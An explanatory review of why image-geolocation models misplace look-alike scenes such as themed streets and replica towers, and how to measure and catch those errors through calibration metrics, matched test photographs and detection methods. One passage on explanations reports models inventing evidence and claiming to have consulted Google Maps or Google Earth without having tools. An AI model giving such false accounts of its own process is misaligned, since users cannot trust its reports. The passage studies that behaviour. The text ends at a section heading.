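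Zhou and colleagues address reliance on a single clue more directly. During training, a second model checks that each described feature matches the marked part of the picture and that the reasoning does not rely too heavily on one clue when others are available. This could help more with a replica tower than with a themed street, where most of the clues imitate Japan. The check also requires the answer to name a specific country and city, which could discourage a model from answering only "East Asia" when the clues conflict.

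### When the user suggests a location

People often tell a chatbot roughly where they think they are. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested how much models rely on such hints and whether they can check a claimed location. They used street-level photographs from 109 sites in 30 cities and five models: Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

In the first task, the prompt began with "I took this photo near" and the name of a real place between 0.5 and 6 km away. The hint was true but too vague to give the answer. Across all models, 24.6% of answers gave the hinted place as the location. Gemini did this least often, at 12.2%, and the smaller Qwen model most often, at 42.3%.

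The models repeated the hinted place almost as often when the hint was poor as when it was good. The rate was 22.9% for places that people rarely use to give directions and 24.4% for places that everyone uses. It was 27.4% for the nearest hints and 24.6% for the furthest.

Whether the models could locate the picture without help mattered more. Zhang and Wang called a site legible if at least half of the answers without a hint fell within 1 km. At the other sites, the typical error was as large as the distance to the hinted place, or slightly smaller for the furthest hints, as one would expect if the models were mostly answering with the hint. At legible sites, the typical error was 69% of that distance for near hints and 24% for far ones. A near hint still reduced Gemini's accuracy at legible sites by an estimated 8.4 percentage points.

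The researchers then added a warning that the user might be wrong and that the model should rely mainly on the picture.

| Sites | Answers repeating the hint | Within 1 km, no warning | Within 1 km, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | 18.7% → 12.6% | 55.2% | 59.2% |
| Not legible | 29.4% → 21.0% | 22.6% | 23.0% |

The warning reduced repetition at all sites but improved accuracy only where the picture contained other clues the model could use. The 0.4-point change in accuracy at the other sites could easily be due to chance.

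In a separate test, Zhang and Wang had three of the models fill in a checklist of visible evidence, covering infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, script and terrain. Accuracy did not change at sites that were hard to read, and the one-point gain at legible sites could be due to chance. But Qian and colleagues found that scores generally rose when they gave models clues that people had identified and verified. These results suggest that models often have more trouble extracting the right clues than organising them.

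In the second task, the models received a photograph and the name of a place and had to determine whether the photograph was taken within 150 metres of it, much as a delivery company might check a driver's photograph. The models accepted 69.9% of true claims and 37.7% of false ones.

A model can score well on true claims simply by accepting most claims, so the researchers used a measure called d′:

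d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of 0 means the model cannot distinguish true claims from false ones. Haiku 4.5 accepted 78.7% of true claims and 61.1% of false ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. Opus 5 rejected more true claims but distinguished the two kinds better, accepting 47.2% of true claims and 13.1% of false ones, for a d′ of about 1.05. When the false place was only 150 to 300 metres away, no model reached a d′ of 1.

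The models stated a confidence of at least 0.8 for 83.8% of the false claims they accepted. The share ranged from 9.8% for Opus 5 to 100% for the smaller Qwen model.

These results apply only indirectly to look-alike scenes. All the hints in the first task were true and within 6 km, whereas someone who asks "Where in Tokyo is this?" about the Foshan street gives a false hint that names a city in another country. In the second task, Zhang and Wang also tested photographs from a different continent than the claimed place, and the models accepted only 5.0% of those claims, but the photographs were not chosen to resemble the claimed place. A themed street would be a harder test because the photograph would appear to support the claim.

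### Forms that do not allow "unknown"

The answer format also affects how sure a model appears. The model declined to name a building in 43.6% of responses when Zhang and Wang allowed "unknown" as an answer, but in only 1.6% when they disallowed it and told the model to guess.

When a model is required to name a place, a guess looks as specific as a well-supported answer. The form had separate fields for confidence, but a person or program that keeps only the place name loses that information. Requiring an answer has much the same effect as giving a classifier a fixed list of places, from which it always picks one.

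Forcing a model to answer can also change its calibration. Suppose a model that is allowed to skip questions answers 56 of 100 with 80% confidence and gets 45 right, so it is well calibrated. If it must answer 42 more and gets only eight of them right, its accuracy falls to 54% (53 of 98). If it also reports 80% confidence for the extra guesses, it is overconfident by 26 percentage points. If it reports about 20% for them, it remains well calibrated. The numbers of correct answers and the confidence levels are invented.

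Zhang and Wang had good reason to force answers, because they wanted to know which building a model would name. Their 43.6% therefore applies to buildings, and does not mean that models would decline to name a country that often.

Other tests impose similar limits. Each EarthWhere question offered four countries, only one of them correct, and no "cannot tell" option. Di Gisi and colleagues' location-only prompt always asked for a place, city, region and country. A wrong answer in such a test may look confident partly because the format called for a definite answer.

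### What search can add

Search can supply knowledge that a model lacks. A search for the tea shop's name could show that the chain has many branches in Guangdong, and a search for Japanese-themed streets in China would probably find news reports about Ichiban Street. *Thinking with Map* (2026) gives a model tools to look up named places and view maps and satellite images. A model with such tools could check whether several shops in a photograph stand next to one another in Tokyo. Street-level images could settle the question, but Zhang and Wang note that mainland China is the largest gap in Mapillary, the volunteer-made collection they used.

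The original can also dominate search results, as it can in a store of photographs. An image search for one of the Foshan lanterns would probably return pictures of Tokyo. If a model instead searches for the words "Tokyo alley with red lanterns", almost every result will mention Tokyo, wherever the photograph was taken. Those results add no evidence about the photograph's location, but the model may treat them as confirmation.

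In EarthWhere, search improved average street-level scores by 6.5% but lowered average accuracy on the country questions by 1.7%. GPT-4o's accuracy on the country questions fell by 13.2%. In one example, it used the trees and fencing in the background to reach the right answer without search, but missed them when it used search. On the mainly European and American street-level images, search raised o3's score from 79.7 to 90.1 but lowered GPT-5's from 78.9 to 75.6.

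*REVERSE* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of teaching a small model to search. The system can enlarge part of a picture, run an image search on it or search the web with text. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B on 2,997 ordinary photographs.

| Version | Within 25 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no tools | 32.3% | 62.6% |
| Original model, with tools | 36.0% | 60.9% |
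| Trained on 4 million located photographs, no tools | 42.5% | 74.8% |
| Also trained to use tools | 48.3% | 73.5% |

Tools helped the original model, which had not learned to use them, locate more places to within 25 km, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that tools hurt such a model is too broad. But the model did slightly worse at 750 km with tools, even though they raised the share of answers in a usable format from 71.3% to 83.0%, which should have improved accuracy at every distance.

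The last two rows matter more for look-alike scenes. Training the model to search raised its accuracy at 25 km by almost six points but did not raise it at 750 km. On these photographs, search helped the model refine guesses that were already roughly right, but there was no sign that it reduced errors large enough to place a picture in a distant country. Results on replicas might differ, because a web page about the replica could correct a very large error.

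A model may find the right page and still give the wrong answer. In one example, image search correctly linked a sculpture to Zuccotti Park in New York, but the original model rejected the match because the buildings looked more like Chicago. It then followed a misleading result from a second search and answered Chicago. The trained version received the same first results, identified the sculpture and confirmed the park with a text search.

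Part of the training addressed this problem. After each search, the model had to mark which results contained useful evidence about the location, and its reward depended on how well its choices matched labels from a larger model. Marking every result as useful earned nothing. If a search on the Foshan street returned eight pages about Tokyo and two about Foshan, the model would have to select the two Foshan pages to earn the full reward. Removing this reward lowered accuracy within 25 km from 45.4% to 43.6% in a shorter training run, so it seems to have helped a little.

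*LocationAgent* (2026) also separates choosing what to investigate from checking the evidence. Its benchmark adds photographs from China, so it matches the Foshan problem more closely than most test sets do, although ordinary Chinese scenes differ from streets built to look Japanese.

### What is a fluent explanation worth?

A detailed explanation can make an answer more convincing without making it more likely to be right. *GeoRC* measured the quality of explanations by comparing them with 800 that three expert GeoGuessr players wrote for 500 scenes. A language model scored each explanation from 0 to 100 on how well its points matched an expert's. The experts scored only 56.7 against one another, because two people can use different clues and both be right.

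| Explanation from | Match with an expert | Right country |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 24.0 | 58.4% |
| Language model told the location but not shown the picture | 18.1 | not applicable |

GPT-4.1's explanations matched the experts' at least as well as the other leading models' did, but it named the right country much less often than those models. The last row also shows that a model can write a plausible list of local features without seeing the photograph. Llama's explanations scored only about six points higher than explanations written without it.

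Some explanations contain invented evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a roadside post as definitive proof of Germany, but the scene was in the Czech Republic. Some explanations also include claims to have consulted Google Maps or Google Earth, although the models had no tools in this test. Qwen3 produced such a claim about Google Earth when it placed an Australian scene in New Zealand.

Naming real clues is also only weak evidence that a model's answer is good. Qian and colleagues scored how many human-verified clues each model used, giving more weight to the more useful ones. The correlation between this score and the quality of the answer ranged from 0.12 to 0.39 across models. GPT-5 was at the low end, perhaps because it discloses only a summary of its reasoning. The researchers found that models often identified several clues correctly but missed the one that would have settled the location.

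If a model writes equally fluent explanations for Tokyo and for a copy of Tokyo, their fluency doesn't help tell the two places apart. A specific claim is more useful because someone can check it against the picture. If the explanation mentions a Guangdong license plate and the plate is clearly visible, the plate is good evidence for Guangdong, however well the model explains it.

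## How can the failure be measured?

A model can do well on a standard geolocation test and still mistake many copies of better-known places for the originals, because copies are rare and the usual scores are averaged over all photographs. Measuring the failure requires a set of photographs of such copies and a record of the model's confidence in each answer. No published benchmark of replicas or themed streets appears to exist, but one would be fairly straightforward to design.

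### Why averages hide it

A low median can hide a few very large errors. PIGEON had a median error of 44 km on 5,000 Street View locations. Haas and colleagues also report that 98.56% of its answers fell within 2,500 km of the true location, which leaves 72 that were further off. Doubling those 72 errors would not change the median.

Very large errors raise the mean. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark, tested models on 1,602 Street View images from 88 countries. The models are now old, but the gap between the two averages is a good example of the problem.

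| Model | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 183 km | 681 km |
| GPT-4o | 216 km | 877 km |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 287 km | 783 km |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 305 km | 752 km |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 382 km | 1,450 km |

o1's median error was 183 km and its mean error was 681 km, so the larger half of its errors must have averaged at least 1,178 km. GPT-4o had the second-lowest median of all the models tested but the fifth-lowest mean. Jay and colleagues attribute the gap between median and mean to outliers on which a model is completely wrong. They do not sort the outliers by cause, so it is unclear from these figures whether any involved look-alike scenes.

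A rare failure may barely change even the mean error. If 1% of the photographs showed the Foshan street and a model placed all of them in Tokyo, 2,900 km away, those errors would add only 29 km to the mean. The 1% is invented, but at that rate a researcher would need about 20,000 random photographs to collect 200 look-alike scenes. Street View is a poor source of these scenes because many of the known copies are in China, where its coverage is thin.

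Looking at the photographs on which a model is least certain does not help much to measure this failure, because a photograph that the model confidently places in the wrong country would not be among them. When Haas and colleagues did this for PIGEON, they found tunnels, open water, forests, dark scenes and football stadiums.

### What do distance scores reward?

Postma and Ramalho used two scores in Bellingcat's test, both based on distance. One is the score from the GeoGuessr game, which Haas and colleagues worked out approximately by recording results. For an error of x km it is:

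score = 5,000 · exp(−x / 1,492.7)

The other, the Mean Log Score, runs from 0 to 100 and gives the same credit for every tenfold improvement in distance, whether from 500 km to 50 km or from 5 km to 500 m. A formula with these properties is:

score = 100 · log(x_max / x) / log(x_max / x_min)

x_min is the distance that earns 100 points, and x_max is the distance that earns none. The table sets x_min to 10 m and x_max to 10,000 km, which are illustrative values, not Bellingcat's.

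| Error | GeoGuessr score (of 5,000) | Logarithmic score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 4,998 | 72 |
| 5 km | 4,983 | 55 |
| 200 km | 4,373 | 28 |
| 2,000 km | 1,309 | 12 |
| 2,900 km (Tokyo for Foshan) | 717 | 9 |
| 10,300 km (Melbourne for Cape Town) | 5 | 0 |

The GeoGuessr score rewards finding the right part of the world but is nearly the same for errors of 500 m and 5 km. The logarithmic score rewards precision over the last few kilometres, which an investigator needs to identify a building.

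Averages of either score can hide errors on look-alike scenes. Suppose a new model halves its error on 99% of photographs but places the other 1%, all look-alike scenes, 2,900 km from their true locations instead of 500 metres. On the logarithmic scale in the table, the improvement adds about five points to the average and the new errors subtract about 0.6, so the new model scores higher although it now fails on every look-alike scene. Neither score takes the model's confidence into account.

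### What do existing benchmarks cover?

*TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a calibration benchmark for geolocation. It has 1,455 ground-level photographs from 80 countries, and models must state the continent, country and coordinates as well as the season and time of day. The researchers measure calibration and break down accuracy by continent, climate, type of environment and main clue, but not by resemblance to another place. They also deliberately limited landmarks and scenes with a lot of text, so a picture of an Eiffel Tower copy or of the signs on Ichiban Street would probably not have qualified.

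Other researchers exclude landmarks too. Zhang and Wang avoided the Eiffel Tower and the Sagrada Família because models locate such places too easily for the results to show differences between models, and because they were studying whether models wrongly name a famous place near the true location. Both reasons make sense for their study, but tests built this way contain few monuments that have replicas.

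Cui, Shi and colleagues (2026) open *GeoMetric* with near-identical towers in Paris, Hangzhou and Shenzhen, and argue that a system that searches by appearance is as likely to retrieve a replica as the original. They test their system on four general benchmarks, where it has the best result in 15 of 20 comparisons. Those results may include some improvement on replicas, but they give no separate figure for replicas.

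The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to what is needed, but it includes only pictures in which a landmark harmed geolocation, so it cannot give a failure rate.

### A test with matched triples

A better test would use sets of three photographs showing a look-alike scene, its original and an ordinary street near the look-alike. For example, one set could combine Foshan's Ichiban Street with a similar shopping street in Tokyo and a plain shopping street a few blocks from Ichiban Street.

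| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Look-alike and ordinary street nearby | How much the resemblance lowers accuracy, given what the model knows about the area |
| Look-alike and original | Whether the model can tell the two apart or gives the same answer for both |
| Original and ordinary street nearby | How much better the model knows the original's region in general |

A low score on the look-alike is hard to interpret without the ordinary street for comparison, as was the case with the low scores on Johannesburg's Chinatown. A researcher also needs the original to rule out that the model failed to recognise either scene.

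The photographs should be new and unpublished, so that a model cannot have been trained on them or find them by image search. The photographer should record the position when taking each one, and a second person should check it against a map before anyone removes the location data from the files. The developer of a commercial model may keep the photographs used to test it, so the test would need new ones from time to time.

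The three photographs should also show similar amounts of their surroundings. When Haas and colleagues gave one version of PIGEON a single image instead of four covering the whole panorama, the share of locations it placed in the correct country fell from 87.6% to 74.7%, and its mean error rose from 316 km to 877 km. Comparing a wide shot of Tokyo with a close-up of Foshan would therefore mix the effect of framing with that of resemblance. Researchers could measure the effect of framing separately by taking one wide and one tight photograph at every site.

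Picking replicas already known to fool a chatbot would exaggerate the failure rate, so researchers should choose the sites before running any model, ideally by a fixed rule such as taking every themed street on an independent list. Zhang and Wang picked 19 of their 109 sites by hand and the other 90 automatically, and they note that the two groups come with different guarantees.

Finally, people need to judge whether each look-alike photograph contains a deciding clue. The judges should know both places well, because general expertise isn't enough. In *TimeSpot*, geography and geology graduates named the right country for only 67.9% of the photographs, while the best model reached 77.6%. Without being told the answer, each judge could say which of the two places a photograph shows and then mark the clue that settled it. If two judges working separately mark the same clue, such as a number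 plate, the picture contains enough evidence to answer correctly. If nobody can tell the places apart, the best possible response is low confidence or a coarser answer.

### What counts as correct?

Confidence can refer to the city, the country or the exact coordinates, so the tester has to specify which. The tester should ask for the probability that the photograph was taken in the named country, and count the answer as correct if the country is right. They could ask separately for the probability that the true location is within 25 km of the stated coordinates.

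The country a model names can be inconsistent with the coordinates it gives. Wasi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the right country for 74.0% of the photographs, but its coordinates were off by an average of 4,720 km. Its country accuracy would have been much lower if it had been scored from the coordinates.

Answers about larger regions need separate scores. If a model outputs "East Asia, 95%" for the Foshan street, it is right about the region. But if that answer were scored together with country-level ones, a model could appear accurate by always naming a continent. The probabilities should also be consistent, so a model should not assign a higher probability to Tokyo than to Japan, or to Japan than to East Asia.

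Some scores need preparation before the calibration measures below apply. Researchers have to add up a classifier's cell probabilities by country, and they need a separate set of photographs to convert cosine similarities into probabilities. They also have to convert ratings. *From Pixels to Places*, which uses a scale from 1 to 5, includes a photograph from the Gulf coast of Mississippi that a model placed at a street address in Fort Worth, Texas, about 840 km away, with a confidence of 2. This rating is low but doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right.

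Researchers also have to define which answers count as placing a picture at the original. A copy of the Eiffel Tower has a single original, so the answer could be Paris. Ichiban Street imitates Japanese streets in general, so any answer in Japan should count. Country names are enough in both cases, but not when a copy is in the same country as its original.

### How many errors, and where do they land?

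Suppose a model names a country for 200 look-alike photographs. It gets 60 wrong, and 45 of those wrong answers name the original's country. These numbers and all the others in this example are invented. Two shares describe the result:

share of images placed at the original = 45 / 200 = 22.5%

share of errors that land at the original = 45 / 60 = 75%

The 22.5% is the chance that a photograph like these is placed at the original. The 75% is the share of errors that land there, a measure much like the distraction likelihood that Irawan and colleagues used for pasted flags. A test should report both, because the share of errors can rise even when fewer photographs are placed at the original. If a later model made 20 errors and 18 of them landed at the original, the share of errors would rise to 90%, but the share of all images would fall to 9%.

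With n independent photographs, an approximate 95% interval for a share p is:

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

This gives intervals of about 17 to 28% for the share of images and 64 to 86% for the share of errors. But photographs of the same street are not independent. If the 200 photographs came from 20 sites with ten each, and results within a site had a correlation of 0.3, they would carry about as much information as 54 independent photographs. The interval for the share of images would then widen to about 11 to 34%. Adding new sites is therefore more useful than taking more photographs at the same ones.

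The ordinary streets provide a baseline. If the model also places four of the 200 in the original's country, it makes that mistake 2% of the time without any resemblance, so the resemblance accounts for about 20.5 of the 22.5 percentage points.

The triples can also be used to compare accuracy. Suppose the model is right on 162 of the ordinary streets (81%) and 140 of the look-alikes (70%). In 36 triples it gets only the ordinary street right, and in 14 it gets only the look-alike right. Accuracy drops by (36 − 14) / 200, or 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 18 if the triples are independent.

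### Is the confidence too high?

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model's stated confidence is always 90%, 70% or 50%. The table shows its answers for the 200 look-alike scenes.

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong, at the original | Wrong, elsewhere | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92 | 35 | 3 | 71% |
| 70% | 36 | 8 | 6 | 72% |
| 50% | 12 | 2 | 6 | 60% |

The mean confidence on the 45 errors at the original is:

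(35 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.5) / 45 = 0.85

That figure alone does not show that the model is overconfident, because it covers only answers already known to be wrong. It is more useful when compared with the mean confidence on right answers (81%) and on other errors (66%). The model's mean confidence is slightly higher when it mistakes a copy for the original than when it is right.

Overconfidence has to be measured over all 200 answers. The calibration gap is mean confidence minus the share of correct answers. Here it is 81% − 70%, or 11 percentage points.

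The gap can hide errors in opposite directions, so researchers often use the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignore its sign and average the results, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

For the look-alikes this comes to 0.125 + 0.005 + 0.010 = 0.14. It is larger than the simple gap of 11 points because, in the simple gap, the model's slight underconfidence at 70% and 50% partly offsets its overconfidence at 90%.

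ECE depends on the choice of bins, and having few answers per bin tends to inflate it. In a bin of 20 answers at 50% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy would typically differ from its confidence by about nine percentage points by chance.

The Brier score works on individual answers. If cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is:

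Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, while one given with 50% confidence scores 0.25. The next table compares the three groups. The results for the ordinary streets and originals are also invented.

| Group | Right country | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 70% | 81% | 0.140 | 0.234 |
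| Ordinary streets nearby | 81% | 81% | 0.000 | 0.136 |
| Originals | 95% | 88% | 0.070 | 0.052 |
| All 600 photographs | 82% | 83% | 0.033 | 0.141 |

The model looks well calibrated over all 600 photographs, although a third of them are look-alikes and it is clearly overconfident on those.

Real models show the same pattern in other tasks. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 13,077 yes-or-no questions about the common ground between two people in a dialogue. In one condition, the ECE was 0.172 overall, but 0.057 on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and 0.484 on those whose correct answer was "no". The model's mean confidence was 93%. In geolocation, Wasi and colleagues found ECEs as low as 0.021 to 0.042 for naming the continent, but their results do not show how calibration differs between look-alike scenes and others.

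A low ECE also does not show that confidence varies with the evidence. A model that gave 70% confidence for every look-alike photograph and was right on 70% of them would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. Its Brier score would be 0.21, slightly better than the 0.234 of the model in the example, so that model's varying confidence scores worse than a constant one.

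*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found a related problem in general tests of vision-language models. Training with VL-Calibration lowered expected calibration error (ECE), but hiding the model's written reasoning then raised its confidence on 8 of 10 benchmarks for a smaller model and 9 of 10 for a larger one. If the confidence had depended on the reasoning, it should usually have fallen. Matched photographs allow a similar check. If a tight crop removes the only number plate, the model's confidence should drop.

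### Does withholding uncertain answers help?

Many users would accept fewer answers if the remaining ones were more reliable. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026), a study of questions about video and sound, measures this trade-off using coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the minimum confidence required to answer lowers coverage and should lower risk.

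| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Errors on ordinary streets | Errors on look-alikes | Look-alikes placed at the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 19.0% | 30.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% | 90% | 15.6% | 28.9% | 23.9% |
| 90% | 65% | 10.0% | 29.2% | 26.9% |

The percentages in the last three columns are shares of the remaining answers. Keeping only the most confident answers nearly halves the error rate on ordinary streets but barely changes it on look-alikes, where the share placed at the original goes up because the model states those errors with high confidence. A user who wanted at most 10% errors could keep 65% of the answers about ordinary streets but could not reach that target on look-alikes with any of these three cut-offs.

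*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models built for geospatial data, reports accuracy at 90% coverage. In the example, that would be 84% for ordinary streets and 71% for look-alikes. The paper also uses the excess area under the risk–coverage curve, which measures how far a model's ranking falls short, across all coverage levels, of an ideal ranking that would withhold every wrong answer before any correct one. Both measures need only a ranking, so researchers can apply them to cosine similarities too.

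### Should a reasonable mistake count for less?

Some wrong answers are easier to defend than others. Bharadwaj, Vashist and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Fail?*, introduced a score for this, Geographic Error Reasonableness (GER). For each photograph that a model places in the wrong country, they find the five most similar photographs in the same test set and count how many come from the country the model named:

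GER = errors with at least τ of the five neighbours from the named country / all errors

The weak version of the score sets τ to 1 and the strong version sets it to 2. A model placed one Malaysian photograph in Singapore, and all five of the photograph's neighbours were from Singapore. It placed another in Brazil, and none of that photograph's neighbours were Brazilian. Bharadwaj and colleagues regard the Singapore answer as visually justified and the Brazil answer as arbitrary.

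One study tested nine open vision-language models with up to 8 billion parameters on three sets of 50,000 to 68,000 images. It measured similarity with two image encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, and the table averages the results.

| Model and test set | Right country | Weak GER | Strong GER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, GeoGuessr-50k | 74.8% | 44.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, CityGuessr | 65.8% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
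| Qwen3-VL-4B, OpenStreetView-5M | 45.5% | 17.1% | 7.8% |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B, GeoGuessr-50k | 35.8% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

The more accurate model also makes more reasonable mistakes by this measure. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues overstate the result when they describe nearly half of Qwen3-VL-4B's errors on GeoGuessr-50k as involving visually indistinguishable countries. A single match among five neighbours is weak evidence, especially in an unbalanced test set. About a fifth of the GeoGuessr-50k images are from the United States, so if the neighbours of a foreign photograph were chosen at random, a wrong answer of "United States" would pass the weak test 67% of the time and the strong test 26% of the time.

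GER also measures the share of justified errors only among errors, so it can improve even as justified errors become less common overall. After Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on images from 20 countries, its accuracy rose from 40.4% to 79.4% and its weak GER from 17.6% to 39.2%, but justified errors fell from about 10.5% to 8.1% of all images.

For look-alike scenes, the score depends heavily on which other photographs are in the test set. If some show the original, a copy of the Eiffel Tower that a model places in France will probably have neighbours from Paris, and GER will count the error as justified. If none do, GER may count the same error as arbitrary. Matched triples would solve this by including the originals, but GER would then probably count most look-alike errors as justified, because the photographs were chosen for their resemblance.

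GER doesn't account for confidence, and a justified mistake can still be harmful when a model assigns it high confidence. A fact-checker may stop looking after reading "Japan, 95%" but has reason to continue after "Probably Japan, 55%". If Japan is wrong, the Brier score penalty is 0.30 for the cautious answer and 0.90 for the confident one. There is a good case for keeping that penalty the same however closely the two places resemble each other, and using GER only to sort errors by likely cause.

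The main objection is that high confidence can be correct for the mixture of photographs a model normally receives, as in the earlier example in which 98% of similar pictures showed the original. The human judgements in the matched test help separate this case from a fault in the model. When people find no deciding clue in a picture, overconfidence mainly shows that the user's photographs differ from that mixture. But if they can point to a clue such as a legible Guangdong number plate, the model is at fault despite the resemblance.

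## How can a single wrong answer be caught?

Someone who uploads one photograph of the Foshan street gets a place name and perhaps a confidence score, but has no true location to compare them with. General methods for spotting doubtful answers look for signs that the model is uncertain, but a look-alike scene may produce none. Other checks look for evidence that the scene is a copy. There appears to be no published test of these methods on replicas or themed streets, so the evidence for them comes from ordinary photographs and other tasks.

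### Rescaling the score

Temperature scaling is a common repair for an overconfident classifier. It divides every logit by the same number, T, before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(zₙ / T))

Engineers choose T using photographs with known locations, usually by finding the value with the smallest average penalty. A T above 1 makes the scores less extreme. For the toy logits of 5, 3 and 1, a T of 2 lowers Tokyo's probability from 0.867 to 0.665 and raises Osaka's to 0.245 and Seoul's to 0.090. Tokyo stays first because dividing by a positive number does not change the order of the logits.

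The method can't single out an imitation because it applies the same T to every photograph. Suppose a model gives odds of 49 to 1 for Japan over China, both for a real alley in Tokyo and for its imitation in Foshan. A T of 2 reduces the odds to 7 to 1 for both photographs, and both scores fall from 98% to 87.5%. Any cut-off that rejects the imitation also rejects the real alley. T is also fitted mostly to ordinary scenes, since they make up nearly all of the photographs used to choose it.

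### Does the picture look unfamiliar?

Some detectors are designed to flag pictures unlike those in the training data. The simplest version treats a low probability for the model's top answer as a warning, and *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) describes it as the standard baseline. Others measure how far a picture's vector lies from the vectors of training images. Either approach might catch an X-ray given to a geolocation model.

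A photograph of a good copy gets a high top probability, and its vector lies close to those of the original. The detector could even flag the wrong street. If the training data contain many photographs of Tokyo alleys and few of Foshan, a plain shopping street in Foshan may be less similar to the training images than the Japanese-themed one nearby.

Researchers have also built geolocation systems that can decline to answer. *Leveraging Selective Prediction for Reliable Image Geolocation* (2021) adds a function that compares the model's confidence at a chosen scale with a threshold, so the system can decline to name a city but still name a country. *GeoToken* (2025) works from large regions down to small ones, choosing each based on the picture and the regions already chosen. Such a system could stop at a larger region when it is uncertain about the next one.

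A coarser answer helps only if it covers both the original and the copy. "East Asia" is correct for the Foshan street, but "Japan" and "Tokyo" are both wrong. If a model mistakes the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas for the one in Paris, even the continent is wrong. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) points out that abstention in general depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimate. With a poor estimate, a system may decline easy pictures and answer risky ones.

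### Densities and second peaks

A model can return a probability density over the whole globe instead of a single point. Dufour, Picard and colleagues (2024) trained such a model in *Around the World in 80 Timesteps*. For each training photograph, they took the true location and a random point on the globe, and picked a position on the shortest path between them. The network learned to predict from the photograph which way and how fast that position should move. To locate a new photograph, the system starts from a random point and follows the predicted directions in small steps. The same network can calculate the density at any point on the globe.

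Dufour and colleagues measure how precisely a picture can be located from the shape of this density:

localizability = ∫ p(y) log₂ p(y) dy

Here p(y) is the density at location y, and the integral covers the whole globe. The value is high when the probability is concentrated in a small area. A featureless beach scored low because its density was spread along most of the world's coastlines. The inside of an American football stadium produced several peaks, around large cities with professional teams. A picture of the Eiffel Tower produced one very sharp peak.

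The model could produce the same sharp peak in Paris for a picture of a replica, and localizability would then not reveal the error. A second peak would be more useful because it would show the user which other place to check. If the model put 85% of the probability around Paris and 10% around Las Vegas, the user could look for a casino in the picture.

A second peak can also come from ordinary resemblance. For a forest track in Québec, *X Marks the Spot* found that its model's output matched both Québec and southern Scandinavia, which have similar conifer forests. One of the three runs shown ended on the wrong continent. The lack of a second peak doesn't show that the answer is right either, because a model trained on almost no pictures of a copy may give the copy's site almost no probability.

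Guidance, a common setting, can also remove the second peak. It makes a model rely more on the picture by exaggerating the difference between its output with the picture and its output without it. Dufour and colleagues found that stronger guidance improved accuracy but concentrated the density on the most probable areas. Their guidance scale of 2 roughly cubes the odds between two places that were equally probable without the picture. Odds of 4 to 1 would become 64 to 1, so a peak with 20% of the probability would shrink to 1.5%. The researchers therefore use guidance to predict a single location but turn it off to calculate densities, and anyone looking for a second peak should do the same.

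### Repeated answers and ensembles

Running a model several times is a rougher way to look for a second peak. *X Marks the Spot* ran its model 16 times on each test image, with different random starting points. It suggests that agreement between the answers indicates confidence and that a split between regions is informative. But the model used guidance throughout, so its answers may agree more often than they would without it.

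The best rules for combining the 16 answers grouped those within 200 km of each other and kept only the largest group. On street-level images, this raised country accuracy for one version of the model from 83.4% to about 84.5%. Keeping the largest group is sensible for choosing one answer, but the smaller groups matter most for catching a look-alike error. If a photo from Guangdong gets 15 answers in Japan and one in Guangdong, these rules discard the only correct answer.

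The number of runs also limits what this method can find. If a model has a 2% chance of placing the image in China on each run and the runs are independent, 16 runs have a 28% chance of producing at least one answer in China. It would take about 149 runs to raise that chance to 95%. If the chance per run were 20%, 16 runs would produce at least one such answer 97% of the time.

An ensemble combines several separately trained models. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, explains how to measure their disagreement:

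disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The table applies the formula to five invented models that choose between Japan and China.

| Probability of Japan from each model | Entropy of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 98%, 98%, 2%, 2% | 0.97 bits | 0.83 bits |
| 60% from all five | 0.97 bits | 0 |
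| 98% from all five | 0.14 bits | 0 |

Disagreement between the models reveals the problem in the first row, and total entropy reveals the uncertainty in the second. Neither reveals the mistake in the third row, where all five models confidently choose the wrong country. This is likely if all five were trained on the same 980 photographs of the original and 20 of the copy. One proposal is to train one of the models on a collection with many more Chinese photographs, which would probably help more than adding five similar models.

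### Confidence stated in words

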